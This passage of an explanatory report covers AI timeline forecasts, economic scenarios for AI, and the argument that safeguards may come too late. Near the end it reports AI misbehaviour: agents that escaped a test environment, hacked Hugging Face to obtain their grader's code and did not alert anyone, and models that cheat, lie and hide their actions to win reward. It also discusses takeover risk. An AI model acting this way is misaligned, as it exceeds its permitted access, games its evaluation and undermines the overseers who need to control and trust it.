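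Growth of 3.5% a year therefore depends on firms leaving cheap, reliable AI unused for decades. That could happen, but the economists weren't sure. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges of forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario, which gave a 10% chance of growth above about 8.4% and a roughly 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in their survey about AI's economic effects was over what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. If Karger and colleagues are right, better measurements of AI's abilities won't bring economists much closer together.

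Published forecasts have a similarly wide range. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023 in which AI adds 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. Daron Acemoglu, one of the most skeptical economists, has estimated that AI adds about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth.

Only 121 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted are in the survey's final sample. The survey also ended before Anthropic's Mythos models and the other large advances of 2026, so participants might give the rapid scenario a higher probability today.

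### From automated tasks to growth, wages and unemployment

Korinek and colleagues model how the American economy would change by the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), co-author Peter McCrory says the scenarios are "not predetermined".

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of work, people use it 40% of the time, and the gain each time is 0.45. The productivity formula therefore gives a rise of about 3% (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45). GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because firms also invest in the computers and other equipment that do the automated work.

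Wages rise by less than GDP. When AI takes over a task, the money that paid a worker goes to whoever owns the machine. Machines also become more expensive to rent because firms can't build them fast enough to meet demand, so their owners keep more of the gain. In the substantial scenario, the average wage rises by 2.1%, compared with over 5% if capital were plentiful.

Unemployment rises because cognitive workers can't change occupation easily. Employers need fewer of them, and wages fall too slowly to keep them all employed, so firms lay some off. Meanwhile, a richer economy needs more electricians, builders and nursing assistants. Displaced office workers can apply for those jobs but are much less likely to get them. In the model, a job search outside a worker's own group of occupations is normally 17% as effective as one inside it. The economists lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario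 and 4% in the extreme one.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
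| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the country is almost a third richer than it would be without AI, but workers earn about the same in total. Nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers earn less, while other workers earn much more because there is a shortage of people to do physical and personal work.

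Even in the extreme scenario, AI doesn't do most of the economy's work, since people use it for only 30% of all work in 2030. With that scenario's capabilities, the formula gives a productivity gain of 14.4% at the scenario's own adoption rate, but only 2.4% at the mid-2026 rate. Someone who looked only at productivity figures could therefore easily mistake very capable AI that few people use for AI that can't do much.

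This also helps explain why the model's results differ so much from the economists' forecasts. GDP grows by about 10% a year between mid-2026 and 2030 in the extreme scenario, while the surveyed economists expected 3.3% even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. The model assumes that adoption rises sixfold in three and a half years, and the economists mostly doubted that anything so fast would happen.

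Outside economists who read a draft of the paper disagreed about which way it errs. Some told Anthropic that the extreme scenario is closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understates effects that are already visible. Several questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. More than one thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, faster discovery adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because new discoveries don't improve AI in the model. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which could hurt the workers whose wages rise most.

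### Whether slow adoption delays the risks

AI could shorten the delay by helping with its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s had to find technical staff, choose software and train everyone to use it. Alexander argues that sufficiently capable AI could do this work itself, including planning the employees' training, starting the day after a company signs a contract. This would help most with tasks such as connecting systems and moving files, and less where the law requires a licensed person or where managers don't want to reorganize their departments.

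Slow adoption may also give less protection than it seems, because AI companies can use their own systems long before other employers do. AI already does most of the hands-on research and engineering at Anthropic, but in mid-2026 it was involved in only one or two percent of work nationwide. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, their systems could become far more capable without much visible change in employment or GDP.

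Alexander thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before ordinary firms have finished adopting AI that is only as good as their staff. He gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, while his median estimate for adoption is ten years.

The same essay also partly supports the other side. Alexander thinks AI could probably take control from humanity only if it were either superhuman and already widely used, or far more powerful still. Slow adoption could therefore delay that danger. He gives a 50% chance that people would lose the ability to stop a hostile AI within ten years of AI being able to do most knowledge work, and a 25% chance within three. It could happen sooner if AI became extremely good at persuading people not to stop it.

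## How past forecasts fared and how the dates have moved

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI in 2040, but many of the people who make such forecasts also predicted what would happen in 2025 and 2026. Most of them underestimated how quickly AI would improve at difficult technical work, and most were right that it would have little effect on the economy by now. Leaders of AI companies tended to expect too much too soon.

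### Forecasts of AI's abilities

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own forecasts and other people's against 18 months of results. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his schedule. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

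Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought in percentage points instead of ratios. If scores double at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes the same time as going from 2% to 4%, so a gain that looks tiny can come just before a large one.

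Another group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and recruited through its newsletter and social media, to forecast the year ahead. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts and the actual results, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
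|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
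| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some of the survey's respondents answered after OpenAI had announced that its o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. The respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, whereas Todd later predicted a lower score for a date one year after the one in the survey.

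The forecasters were less accurate about the consequences of AI progress. They expected the companies to have about half the revenue they did, and expected far more public concern than there was. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

Other forecasters underestimated revenue too. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may turn out too high.

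#### The miss on mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved the first of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi's *AI #196* reports.

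Todd was also wrong about this. He had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, and had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The same researchers put HLMI in 2042, twelve years before they expected the math result. They apparently thought a famous open problem would be harder for AI than every job people do. AI solved the problem first, while still failing at most freelance projects. The result shows that they were badly wrong about mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence that 2042 is too late for HLMI.

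#### Forecasts that held up

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Adoption was slightly higher than expected. Most of the LEAP panel thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. This is a different measure from Korinek and colleagues' 1.4%.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated how fast AI would improve, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 AI Impacts survey with what AI could do six years later, and finds that researchers' expectations for 32 milestones were about right overall. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That record is hard to judge without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time,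 because a forecaster can score well by predicting things that were already likely.

The recent misses are also weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated misses would be. FrontierMath scores, programming scores and solutions to open problems all rose quickly in the same 18 months, probably for much the same reasons, so someone who missed the acceleration would have been wrong about all of them.

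### What company leaders predicted

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies" that year. *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), from the anonymous website Intelligibberish, gives this prediction four out of ten, which seems fair. Programmers took up agents quickly, but few other people did. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes web browsers with built-in agents that struggled to attract users, and a disappointing trial of shopping through ChatGPT at Walmart.

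Elon Musk has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). Repeating this prediction every year will eventually make it correct if AGI ever arrives, but it doesn't give people useful warning of when that will happen.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made predictions that were too early, but by a smaller margin. He predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, which came true at Anthropic but not everywhere by his deadline. At Davos in January 2026, he said the industry was six to 12 months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. In August, AI led only about a quarter of the research and engineering at Anthropic. He will probably miss the Davos deadline too, though perhaps not by much, because AI's share of the work is rising quickly.

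As a rough correction, Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. These leaders benefit from excitement about AI, which is a reason to distrust them, but they also see models that nobody outside their companies has used. Todd's rule comes from near-term predictions, so it may not work for predictions about the 2030s.

In October 2025, Altman also set OpenAI a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet it, according to the Romanian news report *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, 2026). Thirteen months later, the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

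### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario includes enough numbers for its authors to measure real progress against it. For each quantity, they compare the actual change with the change the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the group's August update gives a range of 70% to 90%.

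The average for the 15 predictions graded in February depends on how they are weighted. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Averaging by category, so that computing power doesn't dominate, gave 58% to 66%.

Progress somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario is roughly what its writers should have expected. Scott Alexander, one of those writers, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought slower progress was much more likely than faster. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially all come true by the end of September.

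Critics had a better argument about uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what they predicted, and that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centers. This was a serious weakness because the scenario depends on that speedup. Part of the shortfall came from the authors lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

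By autumn 2026, several real-world figures were ahead of the scenario. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. After METR assessed Anthropic, the authors concluded that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later.

The political predictions have done worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but by August there was no sign that it had done so. The authors had also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they put the lead at two months or less.

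### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The group's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table shows the medians of its two longest-serving forecasters. Only rows with the same milestone are comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
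| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Late 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

#### Later dates in 2025

Most of the move in 2025 came from changes to the group's model. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than AC, went from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides those five years by cause:

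- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before it can automate all coding. The old model had ignored the fact that improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated AI's early contribution.
- About one year came from including the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from new parameter estimates. Of this, 0.6 years reflected real results, because AI's 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted.

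So the forecast changed a lot in response to fairly little news. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he still intuitively expected the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two late, but was mostly deferring to the model.

Some evidence also suggested slower progress. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down. In August, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every 170 days, and projected 80% success on month-long tasks around 2029. At the faster rate measured since then, AI would reach that level in late 2027.

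Newspapers made the change look larger by confusing most likely years with medians. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

#### Earlier dates in spring and summer 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed developments that would make his dates earlier again, including time horizons continuing to grow at their current pace and AI revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely.

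No slowdown came, and in April Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts for AC earlier by about a year and a half or more. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the changes mostly to new evidence. METR's revised tests and newer models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland to shorten his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change was a judgment about what the evidence meant rather than something a measurement required.

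The August revision was smaller and reflected both new evidence and the switch to uplift and revenue. The group's forecasts also now leave out any deliberate slowdown, so a member who had been allowing for one would have given an earlier date for that reason alone.

#### November 2026

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. They inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

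In the group's model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but the group concluded that its model was probably wrong. They haven't settled on where the error is.

They then estimated the date in several other ways. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, mid-2028 by extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report, and late 2027 by extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI leads. They also returned to the old model and kept only the simulated runs in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 by November. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because that ruled out some of the runs with the steepest growth.

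These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most rely on data from one company, and several start from the same METR estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the pace had risen only 1.3-fold, in which case AI's share would be a speed-up of about 1.2, which would be much less surprising. Filtering the old model is also questionable, because the few runs that survive come from a model that has just failed a test. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the analysis may contain errors.

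Others had also expected less. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. In a METR (2025) study, experts thought progress would probably triple in speed if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters doubted this. By October 2026, the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled while people were still leading the research.

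### Other forecasters who moved, and some who didn't

Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he says that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's advances in mathematics were a major reason for the change.

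Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that AI would take off gradually, gave three days of talks that month. Zvi reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

Many forecasters' dates have moved in the same pattern as the AI Futures Project's. In 2023 and 2024, most of the well-known people who have published at least two dates for something like AGI moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, while Todd moved his earlier. Everyone in the group who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Their definitions of AGI vary, so the direction of each change is more reliable than the dates themselves. According to HotNews.ro, Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian that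 many people pushed their dates back in 2025 because they noticed how uneven AI's performance was.

Zvi hardly changed his forecast in November, because he had already taken the companies' own statements seriously. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Zvi puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

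In late November, Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation was still 2040. He can accept fast progress on benchmarks without changing that date, because he doubts that benchmarks measure what most jobs require.

### What the changes say about the forecasts

A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecast will move. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and expects next year's news to either raise that to 60% or lower it to 20%. Their 40% is right if they think the two are equally likely, but if they are fairly sure the forecast will rise, it should already be above 40%.

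This rule applies to the probability for a fixed year, but a forecaster's median date can move later without any mistake on their part. Someone who always thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI in the next 12 months has a median between six and seven years away, and it moves a year later for every year that AGI doesn't arrive. Nine uneventful months could therefore explain only about nine months of Kokotajlo's two-and-a-half-year shift in 2025.

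A forecaster whose median keeps moving earlier may be updating too slowly. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 by April 2025. If each of these five moves had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been 1 in 16. He began by assuming that people who work on AI safety are biased towards early dates, and seems to have given up that assumption too slowly. AI Impacts' combined date for HLMI has also moved earlier in every round, which suggests that researchers as a group may have been slow to react. A forecaster who notices such a pattern has a reason to move their date further than the latest news seems to justify.

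The reversals of 2025 and 2026 point to a different problem. Forecasters who estimate growth rates from a year or two of data will keep changing their dates by years, because a small change in the rate moves the projected date a lot. Lifland's median for SAR moved by about three years in three months, largely because of one report, and a disappointing report next spring could presumably move it back. These forecasters' ranges probably describe what they know better than their medians do. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates for AC in August were more than 40 years apart.

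### Why accurate benchmark forecasts don't settle the date

People who predicted benchmark scores well in 2025 have shown that they understand how quickly AI improves on benchmarks. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive also requires judging how benchmark scores relate to ordinary work, which the results so far have hardly tested. This may be why people in the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

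Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, which tests skills that AI research needs. By the end of 2025, AI had scored slightly above the human experts on the test but could not replace them at their jobs. The test's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness because it comes from paying customers, and almost everyone underestimated how much AI would earn. That counts against the prediction that AI would impress researchers without becoming useful. But AI could earn this much while leaving most of the economy untouched, and the forecasters who expected little change in GDP and employment have been right so far. They and the people who foresaw the breakthroughs in mathematics could both remain right for several more years.

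## The argument that safeguards may not be ready in time

The forecasts are too uncertain to tell governments how long they have to prepare. People who worry that safeguards will come too late accept this uncertainty. Their argument combines four claims:

- AI that outperforms people at most valuable work may arrive within years.
- Adequate safeguards depend on research, testing, standards and law, which usually take longer.
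- Competition discourages companies and countries from waiting for them.
- Some failures of very capable AI would be hard to reverse.

If all four claims are true, people may have to deal with very capable AI before they know how to keep it safe, and may not be able to correct their mistakes. Showing that one claim is uncertain weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it, because its conclusion is only about what may happen.

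### Dalrymple's warning

David Dalrymple made this argument to The Guardian in January 2026. At the time he ran a safety program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. He was concerned about AI that can do everything people do to get things done in the world, but better. Such AI would outcompete people in every area they need to dominate to keep control of their civilization. NDTV's *AI Advancing Too Fast?* quotes much of what he said.

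He said it was "not science fiction" to project that within five years machines will do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people. That claim is a little weaker than predicting that they will. It covers only "most" tasks, so it is compatible with the much later dates that surveys give for machines doing every task. He added that people in government know much less than people in AI companies about the breakthroughs that may be coming.

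Dalrymple warned governments not to assume that advanced AI systems will be reliable. He thought the science needed to guarantee reliability was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure to move quickly. He saw controlling and limiting the harm as the next best thing, which people might manage in time. For an AI that helps run a power grid, a guarantee might be a proof that it will never cause a blackout. Limiting the harm might mean a simple separate system that rejects dangerous commands, and staff who can still run the grid by hand.

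He also predicted that by late 2026 AI would be able to automate a full day of research and development work, and that this would speed up AI progress further. The best models passed that length on METR's tests well before the end of the year, sooner than he predicted. But he was somewhat early about real research, where OpenAI's agents were still failing at most tasks of about that length in October. AI progress has sped up as he expected, at least at Anthropic, so the forecast has held up well overall.

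Dalrymple himself has become less worried. He left ARIA in April 2026, and Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. He was a leading advocate of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a safety specification, but he now puts more hope in AI systems that come to hold good values themselves. He seems to have changed his mind about how to make AI safe rather than about how soon it will arrive.

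### An old problem with new technology

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse if they prove wrong.

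In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and 24 colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They noted that society took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warned that decades could be too long for AI. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety research.

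Bengio and his colleagues also wanted governments to write rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and relax if progress slowed. Governments can write such rules without forecasting a date. But the rules depend on good measurements of what AI can do, and on companies sharing those measurements before the danger arrives.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, called a related problem the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when a risk appears. In Collingridge's account, people who wait can still act, but acting is much more expensive. If AI improves fast enough, the evidence may come too late for them to act at all.

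### Why an early median isn't necessary

The argument depends on the chance that very capable AI arrives before adequate safeguards do. For each year, multiply the chance that the AI arrives in that year by the chance that safeguards aren't ready by then, and add up the results:

chance AI arrives first = sum over all years t of P(AI arrives in t) × P(safeguards not ready by t)

(This assumes that the two dates are independent.)

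Suppose, for illustration only, that very capable AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, a 40% chance in 2032 and a 30% chance in 2040, and that safeguards will be ready in 2034. The AI would then have a 70% chance of arriving before the safeguards, which is the combined chance of it arriving in 2028 or 2032.

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption. The last column gives the average wait for safeguards after the AI arrives, counting the wait as zero when safeguards come first.

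| Assumption | Median arrival of AI | Chance AI arrives first | Average wait for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2032 | 70% | 2.6 years |
| Chances of 30%, 10% and 60% instead | 2040 | 40% | 2.0 years |
| AI arrives one year later in every case | 2033 | 70% | 1.9 years |
| AI arrives three years later in every case | 2035 | 30% | 0.9 years |
| Safeguards ready three years earlier, in 2031 | 2032 | 30% | 0.9 years |

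If the median forecast for the AI's arrival is 2040, six years after the safeguards are ready, there is still a 40% chance that the AI arrives first. So even someone who rejects every published forecast with an early median has good reason to worry.

Bringing the safeguards forward by three years helps exactly as much as delaying the AI by three years. This is one way to understand Dalrymple's advice, since safeguards that only limit harm should be ready sooner than a science of reliability. In this example, delaying the AI by one year shortens the dangerous period but doesn't change the chance that the AI arrives first.

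These percentages are not the chance of a disaster, which also depends on how likely an irreversible failure is if AI arrives before the safeguards. If that likelihood were 10%, the original example would give a 7% chance of such a failure. People who agree about when AI and the safeguards will arrive can therefore still disagree a great deal about the danger.

The spread of dates also affects which plans are good. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than we would have with superintelligence in 2027, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

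### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the first government responses to AI were at least a year behind the technology. By September he also wanted the technology to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and an incident in July involving OpenAI's agents had alarmed him.

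The agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One agent led the attack and about 700 followed, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Most were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade their work. None alerted a person, and at most six considered doing so.

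Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries about what a more capable group of agents would do if it were just as misaligned, with goals that differed as much from what people want. He thought that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development. He wants it to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts:

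1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need an exemption from American antitrust law to do this, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains.
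3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. It might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles.

#### Who agreed

In a July open letter, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had already asked for something similar. They asked the US government to support developing tools for slowing automated AI research across all companies and countries, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the letter in full.

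Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the day the essay came out and said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But Musk's entire response was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

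#### Who objected

Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports that President Trump had considered further controls on AI after the Hugging Face attack. In September he called the warnings a hoax and said that whoever wins AI wins. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also thought the risks were overblown. House Speaker Mike Johnson feared that rushed regulation would lose the race to China, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

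David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop acting as if they needed permission. He suspected that they wanted rules to hold back newer rivals and feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The companies may well have had such motives, but that isn't evidence of whether AI is improving faster than safety work.

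Others thought the plan was too weak. Infobae noted that Anthropic promised to let outsiders monitor it but didn't promise to slow down on its own. After Amodei published a second essay on November 30, Representative Greg Casar renewed his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such AI first.

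### Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano went further than Amodei in November. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. Christiano helped invent the technique that made modern chatbots possible, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself.

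Christiano also thinks the danger could come soon. Dwarkesh Patel summarized his view as a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In one lecture, he said there was "material risk" of a takeover within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). On Patel's podcast, he gave a range of six to 12 months. These are one expert's judgments, and nobody has a way to measure such probabilities.

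He argues, in part, that companies reward AI models for high scores during training, and that the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

Paul Christiano argues for slowing down now because companies may not be able to do so later. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back after seeing signs of danger, he thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. He also doubts that current risk assessments would catch the danger in time. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* concludes that companies should pause progress on the most advanced AI algorithms until security and alignment are ready.

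The ability to stop safely is itself a safeguard, and it takes time to build. A government that plans to wait for clear danger before ordering a halt therefore has to prepare well in advance.

### Whether safeguards really take longer

Safety research is slow now but may speed up as AI improves, because AI can write code, run experiments and search for flaws in other AI systems. Safeguards could therefore be ready sooner, though the same progress also brings the danger closer.

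But speeding up AI development and work on safeguards equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose very capable AI is six years away and safeguards are eight years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the AI arrives after three years and the safeguards after four. The gap shrinks from two years to one, but the AI still comes first. If half the work on safeguards consists of legislation and slow testing that AI can't speed up, the safeguards take six years and the gap grows to three.

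AI would therefore have to help safety work more than it helps the rest of AI research. It may well help safety work less, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and nobody has a reliable automatic check for whether an AI's goals are safe. Zvi's *AI #194* mentions that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. People would also have to trust the AI that does the safety work. According to BetaKit, Christiano expects people to rely on AI to review other AI, even though AI can hide what it is doing.

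#### Learning from use

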